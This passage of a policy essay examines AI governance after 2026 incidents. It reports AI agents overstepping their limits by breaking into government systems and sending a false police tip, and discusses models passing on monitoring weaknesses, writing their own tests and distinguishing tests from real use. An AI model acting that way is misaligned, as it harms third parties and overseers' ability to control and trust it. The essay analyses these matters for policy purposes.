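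The government was slow too. A message about a foreign company's AI agent breaking into a state system went to the same inbox as tips from amateur researchers, and it took nine days to reach the officials responsible for cybersecurity policy. A legal duty to report would be more useful if reports had to go to an office that is open around the clock.

The police in Philadelphia were less likely to discover the AI's involvement on their own. The spam filter protected detectives from a false lead, but it also left nobody at the department with a reason to look at the tip. Without Anthropic's notice, the police would probably never have known that an AI had sent it.

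Companies do not always disclose incidents voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That is a good disclosure record by industry standards, but outsiders can't tell how many cases remain unpublished.

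### Who had a legal duty to report

Probably neither company had a legal duty to report the incident. Most laws on reporting data breaches put the duty on the organisation that holds the data. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains access to personal information and serious harm is likely. Services Australia would have had that duty, and only if the agent had reached personal information. In the United States, federal agencies must tell Congress about major security incidents on their own systems, but the intruder has no such duty there either.

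Placing the duty to report on the victim makes sense for ordinary hacking, because a criminal will not report the crime and the victim is usually the first to find out. In the agent incidents, the developer had records of everything its agent did, but the victims knew nothing and could not report until the developer told them.

California's new duty on developers probably did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the agents are not known to have deceived OpenAI or Anthropic to escape their controls. Australia's government announced plans on 10 November to fill this gap with an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

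### Whether anyone broke the law

Hacking laws were written for people who break in knowingly. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to use the web, but nothing suggests they intended the agents to break into the SEC's systems. Prosecutors would have a hard case against a company whose agent hacked a website unprompted, though an easy one against a person who told an agent to do it.

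Victims can also sue under the same act, but not for the negligent design of software. OpenAI could argue that its mistake was exactly that. The agencies could reply that OpenAI was running the agent as well as designing it, which seems a better description of what happened.

Australia's Criminal Code also requires an offender to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. Unusually, the code allows a "corporate culture" that tolerates an offence to count as fault by a company. This might help a prosecutor show that OpenAI was too lax about what its agents did. But the code treats the acts of a company's employees, officers and agents as the company's own, and it is doubtful that an AI agent is an "agent" in this sense. TechCrunch reported in September that Australia would investigate whether the breach was illegal.

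The false tip raises the same problem. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when the person knows they have none. Anthropic's staff did not know about the tip when Claude sent it, and a model cannot be a defendant.

Negligence law does not require intent. A claimant would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage. The failure to take reasonable care might be fairly easy to show, because running an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards looks careless, especially if OpenAI already knew about the German wiki. Damage is harder to show. The agencies lost staff time and had to repair a server, and courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. Privacy claims would fail for a similar reason if, as OpenAI says, no personal information was involved.

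By early December nobody had announced a prosecution, fine or court judgment over any of the three incidents, but OpenAI's reputation suffered. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. OpenAI conceded that day that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

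### The case for existing institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against treating AI as exceptional in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. This gives institutions time to adapt. They also argue that engineers already know how to limit the damage from unreliable components, for example by monitoring them and giving each one access only to what it needs, so safety does not depend mainly on giving a model the right goals.

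Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over restricting who may build powerful models. They think a system that badly misinterprets its instructions would usually fail at minor tasks first, and its owners would then fix it or not trust it with important ones.

The incidents support much of this argument. The failures were minor. A spam filter stopped the false tip, and the Medicare agent apparently never reached patient records. Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access, an ordinary engineering control of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

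But their argument about slow adoption does not help much here, because Services Australia had not adopted OpenAI's agent. An institution can refuse to use AI and still have to deal with someone else's. The agents also reached live government systems during training and testing, when developers are supposed to find the failures that would make a model unsafe to deploy.

Courts can adapt old rules to AI when there is a clear victim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada, under existing law, to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

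Product liability can go further, because an injured person can often recover damages from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such a claim against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software explicitly, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules compensate people, not organisations, so they would not help an agency like Services Australia. It is also unclear how far product liability covers an agent that its developer never sold.

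The largest current test of general law is a set of lawsuits over ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, reports their central claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

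Misleading customers about safety is a standard consumer-protection complaint for any product. An attorney general can bring one on behalf of the public, and in most states can ask a court to order changes in the company's conduct as well as fines. If the states win, they could improve ChatGPT's treatment of children without any legislature passing an AI law. But ChatGPT had been available for almost four years when the eight states sued. Their theory also depends on OpenAI having made promises to customers, and the SEC and Services Australia were not customers of the agents that got into their systems.

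The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) surveys laws that the executive branch could use without waiting for Congress. They include the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive practices. President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, in an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

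The export controls on Anthropic's Fable confirmed that old laws can give the executive branch very strong powers. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House also directed AI firms to secure their systems after Anthropic's October report. But these laws permit the executive branch to act without requiring it to, and each administration can drop what the last one did.

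### The limits of liability

Critics of relying on liability say it works only after someone is hurt, usually requires proof of fault, and cannot repair a catastrophe. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines when these weaknesses matter. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because they can choose the cheapest precautions themselves. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or could escape being sued. The paper also considers the cost of administering liability and regulation.

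AI developers know much more about their models than officials do, which is an argument for liability. But the incidents show how easily developers could escape a lawsuit. For almost three months, neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police knew that anything had happened. A company that expects its victims never to find out has little financial reason to prevent the harm, and publishing its own mistakes makes a lawsuit more likely. Relying on liability alone would therefore discourage the disclosures that revealed most of these cases.

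The incidents were too small to test whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and there is a 1 percent chance that its model will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution that eliminated the risk for $3 billion would therefore be worth the cost to society but not to the company. No payment would be an adequate remedy if the catastrophe killed enough people or disrupted the courts themselves.

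In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for catastrophic risks while it still could. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

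The Medicare breach is close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since an agent with the same freedom and more ability might have done far worse. But punitive damages require someone to win a lawsuit first, and the likely claimants here have suffered little loss. They would also have to persuade a court that the breach was evidence of a much greater danger. Weil's approach could work well after an accident that injured several people, but it would probably miss the smaller warnings, which are the most useful because they come early.

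Liability and regulation can work together, as they do for cars and medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and their recommendations include a duty to report adverse events. The "normal technology" argument therefore supports extending to AI the reporting rules that other risky industries have.

Reporting rules would still not protect the first victim. Anthropic took its evaluations off the live internet only after its models had interfered with other people's websites. An agent that will eventually use the web is harder to test without web access, so developers could instead let test agents reach only approved websites or copies of real ones. Either precaution would probably have prevented all three incidents, and a regulator could have required one in advance.

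## The UN panel, the Paris Call and the proposed Manchester Compact

The Medicare breach happened on an Australian server, but OpenAI would have had to take the precautions against it in the United States. Australia can penalise a foreign developer that does business there, but it cannot easily inspect the developer's laboratory. International bodies can help by establishing facts that governments accept, agreeing on principles, or setting binding rules. In 2026 most of their work was on the first two.

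| Initiative | Job | Who takes part | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Facts | Independent experts, advised by about 30 governments | None |
| UN scientific panel | Facts | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | None |
| National AI institutes | Facts | Government researchers | They test models mostly by agreement |
| UN Global Dialogue | Principles | All UN members | None |
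| Paris Call | Principles | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises |
| Manchester Compact | Principles | The G20, if it agrees | Undecided |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding rules | Countries that ratify it | Binds governments, not companies directly |

### Who establishes the facts

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate an adviser, but independent experts write it. The second full edition, published in February 2026, reviews the research on what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It deliberately recommends no policies. It found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes testing before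 release less reliable.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger claim to speak for the world. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from a list proposed by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The United States voted against the appointments. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. On 21 September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. (Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the AI Safety Index.)

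Both groups depend largely on what other people publish, but national AI institutes can test the models themselves. Rishi Sunak set up the British institute as prime minister because, he told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." It is now a directorate of the government's technology department and belongs to a network of institutes that began in 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Each government staffs its own institute, and the network has no authority over any of them. Chesterman points out that the British and American institutes, the two most prominent, both dropped "safety" from their names within two years of the Bletchley summit.

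Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work, and the government promised to publish guidance on evaluating models at the network's July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In a separate study of hacking ability, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. International negotiators need this information because, if anyone can download a comparable model within about half a year, restricting access to the closed one delays access to its capabilities by roughly that long.

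The institute's main weakness is that it relies on developers to cooperate. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned the prime minister about this in the Commons. If the institute tests only the models it is offered, it can still establish useful facts about those, but it may know least about the most important model.

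The institute has also been slow to respond to Parliament. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained in September that the institute had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away.

### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November about how quickly AI was advancing and whether people could keep control of it. He asked them to publish the letter the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

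The growth figures that reached the press concern hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, reports Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Length here means roughly how long a skilled person would need for the task. If the doubling time is $d$ months, the length grows in a year by a factor of

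$$2^{12/d}.$$

That is about 2.8 when $d$ is eight and 5.3 when $d$ is five. If a model could manage a one-hour task, its successor a year later could manage a task of nearly three hours at the old rate, or more than five at the new one.

The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months". They said present safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that nobody has reliable evidence these techniques will be good enough for much more capable AI. These passages come from The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

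The judgement about safety methods is the most useful part for a regulator because it does not depend on a forecast. A lack of evidence that a safeguard will work does not show that it will fail. But an aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design is safe before anyone flies in it, and no country yet requires the same of a developer planning a much more capable model.

### Recursive self-improvement and rules tied to release

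The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, distinguishes AI R&D automation from recursive self-improvement, which people often confuse. AI R&D automation is the growing use of AI to do AI research. Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which the whole process needs no human intervention.

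Both involve the same feedback loop, in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. But research may also get harder or hit some other limit, and the institute says progress could slow down as well as speed up. If it does speed up, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards against them.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its models write more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase and lead 26 percent of its AI research and development work. The high share of code is weaker evidence of automated research than it sounds, because writing code may not be what slows researchers down.

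A better measure is how much faster the models are improving. METR, an outside group, used internal data and documents to estimate this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a plausible range for this figure of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

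Some rough arithmetic helps to interpret this. If the pace has risen by a factor $r$, and greater use of AI accounts for a share $s$ of the increase, AI's added contribution to the present pace is

$$\frac{s(r-1)}{r}.$$

With $r = 2$ and $s$ just over one half, that comes to a little over 25 percent. With $r = 1.3$ it is about 12 percent, and with $r = 3$ about a third. The true figures may be higher, because METR's "majority" could mean anything above half. Even so, researchers are still running the laboratory, with the help of very productive tools.

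Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that new data may not settle the question because each side interprets the evidence through different assumptions about how research works. An "intelligence explosion" could therefore be hard to detect in advance and equally hard to rule out.

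CSET also notes that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A rule that applies only from release can miss this use entirely. Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and has it do most of the work of building model B. In April, B starts building model C, which the company releases in June. A regulator who tests models only on release first sees C then, after the company has relied on A and B for five months. If A tended to weaken monitoring, it might have passed this on through the training data it prepared for B. B might even have written the tests that C passed. The regulator could examine C thoroughly and still not find out where a problem came from, and the company might never release A or B.

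Some existing rules would cover part of this. Under California's rules on internal use, the state might get one or two risk summaries between January and June, but it could not stop the work. A better trigger might be AI taking over a given part of the research, but officials would need a reliable way to measure that. It would be sensible to track how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

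The figures are hard to get. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked for the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

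That is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in confidence. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, made this point the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The episode is awkward for efforts to establish facts, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, though no law required it, and Parliament still had to ask the company for the evidence behind a finding that both describe as serious.

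### From the UN to the Paris Call

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the most inclusive forum for discussing principles because all member states can take part, including the 118 that had joined none of the seven initiatives the UN's advisers examined in 2024. The General Assembly created it at the same time as the scientific panel and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue excludes military uses of AI. It produces a co-chairs' summary rather than a treaty, so it can show where countries agree but cannot commit them to anything.

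AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September. According to Aguirre, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then briefed the Security Council with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. On both points, the companies wanted more international coordination than the American government did.

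On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports signatures from six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

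Google's and Meta's absence is a little puzzling, since both signed the White House accord in September, which calls for an outside auditor. They may object to something else in the Paris Call, or they may prefer to make promises to their own government.

OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia. Without a deadline, nobody could say whether a delay like that would break a promise to share alerts. The phrase "where appropriate" is also vague, because the Call leaves unclear who decides when outside testing is appropriate. If the developer decides, the promise adds little to what companies already do.

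### Britain's four guardrails

Burnham proposed his Manchester Compact on 30 November, a few days after a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. He wants the G20 to agree on the compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

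- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The second and third could become rules fairly easily. Legislators would need to define an incident, set a deadline and decide who counts as independent, and the EU, California and New York have already answered some of these questions. The first is an aim that, by the institute's own assessment, present safety methods may not achieve. The fourth is so broad that almost any government could say it complies. None of the four yet specifies which models or companies it covers, so a developer could not tell whether an internal model used only for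 research would be covered.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example of a more exact promise. It would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, with fines for companies that don't comply. But the duty to report would fall on the organisations attacked, and the AI incidents of 2026 showed that the developer may be the only one who knows an incident has happened.

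The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so Trump's position in September makes a demanding text unlikely unless he changes his mind. Britain could get a stronger agreement from a smaller group, but that group would leave out the two countries where most frontier developers are based. The technical work may be the most practical part of the plan, because a government with no testers of its own could use a common test even if the leaders never agreed on a compact. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

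Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If progress continued at the rate given in the institute's letter, AI would by then be able to complete hacking tasks more than five times as long as those it can complete today.

### The Council of Europe convention

Only one of these initiatives is a treaty with binding obligations on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. (China's new World AI Cooperation Organization also rests on an international agreement, but apparently not one that limits AI.)

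The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a country can either apply the convention's duties or address the same risks in another way. National defence is outside its scope, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Members must report to one another on what they have done, but no international regulator can fine a developer.

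The convention will enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. By the end of 2025, too few had done so.

Even when in force, the convention would be poorly suited to governing recursive self-improvement. It exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover an agent that escaped and read patients' medical records, but probably not a model that designed its successor inside a laboratory. The drafters wrote the convention mainly for uses such as automated decisions about benefits or policing, where it may do a lot of good.

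### Gradual agreement or crisis

Many international rules began as voluntary texts, and some people hope the Paris Call and similar texts will also become rules. Chesterman finds a version of this view in Maas's book on global AI governance. Maas thinks small, informal groups of like-minded participants can agree on norms that become the basis for wider cooperation, even if this leaves the system more fragmented. Overlapping bodies can also try different approaches and learn from one another.

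Chesterman doubts there is enough time for this. He argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, just as it took the First World War to create the League of Nations and the Second to create the United Nations. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

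Voluntary agreements on AI have already become binding in some places. The OECD's 2019 AI principles are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's. In California, company safety frameworks went from voluntary policies to legal duties within about two years, without a catastrophe prompting the change. In these cases, though, a legislature or a treaty conference was ready to turn the text into law. There is no global legislature, and the two most important countries would have to consent to any binding global rules.

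The events of 2026 give the other side some support. The attack on Hugging Face came before the UN panel's warning, the 22-country declaration and the Paris Call, and Burnham spoke days after the attack on the pensions ministry. But these shocks led to more principles and no binding international rule, perhaps because they were too small.

Larger shocks have not always led to quick international action either. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but governments did not ban its use in war until 1925 or agree to ban its possession until 1993. If AI research is accelerating as METR estimates, action this slow would come too late. Loss of control also poses a problem of its own, because a crisis bad enough to persuade Washington and Beijing to act might be irreversible.

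Chesterman mentions one encouraging exception, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two years earlier, countries had signed a convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on the chemicals. Within weeks of the signing, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so governments had alarming evidence and a forum in which to act on it without waiting for mass casualties. AI is a harder case, because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

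The ozone case still makes the gradual approach look more worthwhile than Chesterman suggests, provided that the early texts are specific enough to build on. The UN panel and the national institutes could supply the evidence, but the Paris Call does not yet have much of the detail a binding text would need. If a serious accident persuaded its signatories to make it binding, they would still have to decide how many hours a company has to raise the alarm, whom it must tell, and whether the duty covers a model it never meant to release.

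## Proposals for an international agency or a treaty on superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency with far more power than any body the UN or the G20 is now discussing. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would have authority over every project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model.

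Under OpenAI's proposal, companies and open-source projects could build anything below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI considered the models of 2023 far below that threshold, a position that suited its lobbying over the EU's AI Act at the time. Each country would decide what an AI may say. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain what would happen to a country that refused inspections.

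OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. It rejected a ban, arguing that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail, because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more people are trying to build it.

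UN Secretary-General Guterres supported the idea of an agency soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single agency, which is what has happened so far.

### What an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the possible work among four bodies. Its writers included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

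| Body | Job | Existing example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
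| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

OpenAI's proposed agency would be a strong version of the Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues describe. In weaker versions, countries could report on their own compliance, or the organisation could check that each country's regulator was doing its job, as the civil aviation body does. Ho and colleagues expect data centre inspections, the most intrusive option, to be the hardest to agree on.

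Aviation also offers a model for getting countries to join. States can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack the aviation body's certification, and could similarly refuse to import AI from countries that failed an AI organisation's checks. This would put pressure on a country whose developers want foreign customers, but would do little about a developer that kept its best model for its own research.

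*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, found 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. One of these, stabilisation and emergency response, has no counterpart among Ho and colleagues' four bodies. This now looks like an omission, because when OpenAI discovered in the summer of 2026 that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, no international body was responsible for warning the victims. Maas and Villalobos caution that states have lately preferred to adapt existing institutions, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

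### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, argues that the differences between nuclear technology and AI are useful because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a reply to critics of an IAEA for AI, who often say that the two technologies are too different to compare.

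Nuclear inspectors count material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. An AI inspector would count chips and the operations they perform, but the number of operations needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that it drops about tenfold every two years.

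A large data centre is probably no easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, since it uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. The trained model it produces is much easier to hide. Shipping uranium abroad reduces a country's stock, which an inspector can notice, but copying a model leaves nothing missing.

Another difference is that governments built the first nuclear weapons and controlled the material for them, while private companies own most AI chips. These chips also run ordinary chatbots, so inspectors would enter commercial buildings containing trade secrets and customers' data.

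Countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly because it promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the option of building weapons. An AI treaty could similarly offer chips or access to models. But unlike a power reactor, which is not itself a weapon, a single general-purpose model may be able to help develop both medicines and pathogens. Offering these incentives could therefore spread the dangers the treaty was meant to contain.

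The reward also has to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, write that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. American and Chinese leaders do not yet have a similar view of AI.

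Finally, nuclear agreements took a long time. The NPT entered into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the computing cost of a given capability keeps falling tenfold every two years, then over nine years it falls by a factor of

$$10^{9/2} \approx 32{,}000.$$

A limit on training compute that was right when such talks began would be uselessly high by the time anyone signed.

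The IAEA's record also raises doubts about using it as a model. Quartz pointed out in its coverage of OpenAI's proposal that North Korea joined the agency in 1974, later expelled its inspectors and left in 1994. In 2019 the agency's head said it was struggling to keep up with inspections because its budget had been cut and nuclear technology had become easier to obtain.

### Demands for a ban

By 2025 many people were asking for the ban that OpenAI had dismissed. In September more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviors and uses to prohibit. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without permission. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

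The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or which countries' publics would have to support development.

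Short demands like these can attract signatures from people who would disagree about the details, but a regulator could not enforce either one as written. A red line against self-copying describes the danger directly, but a developer may discover only after training a model that it crosses the line. A ban on superintelligence has to stop developers before anyone knows whether they have built it. Both need a rule about something inspectors can measure beforehand.

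### A complete draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such rules as a draft agreement with 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Unlike OpenAI's post, their draft answers all six questions that define a governance model.

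The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty's duties do not depend on whether a system meets the definition. If a developer trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the problem that OpenAI and Microsoft had with "AGI", but it also means that some harmless projects would be treated as attempts to build superintelligence.

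| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Prior approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| More than 10^24 | Ban |
| More than 10^23 to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would have stopped models already in use when the draft appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and better methods keep making models of any given size more capable. In the monitored range, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training run in writing.

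The treaty would also require governments to register chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these groups, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The number 16 comes from a calculation. If $N$ chips each perform $s$ operations per second and run at a fraction $u$ of full speed, then $C$ operations take

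$$t = \frac{C}{N s u}.$$

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At half speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A banned training run on unregistered chips would therefore be impractically slow. But the same chips could reach 10^23 in about ten weeks, which is enough to break the ban on retraining older models. The draft lets its technical body change these figures, and this one seems to need changing.

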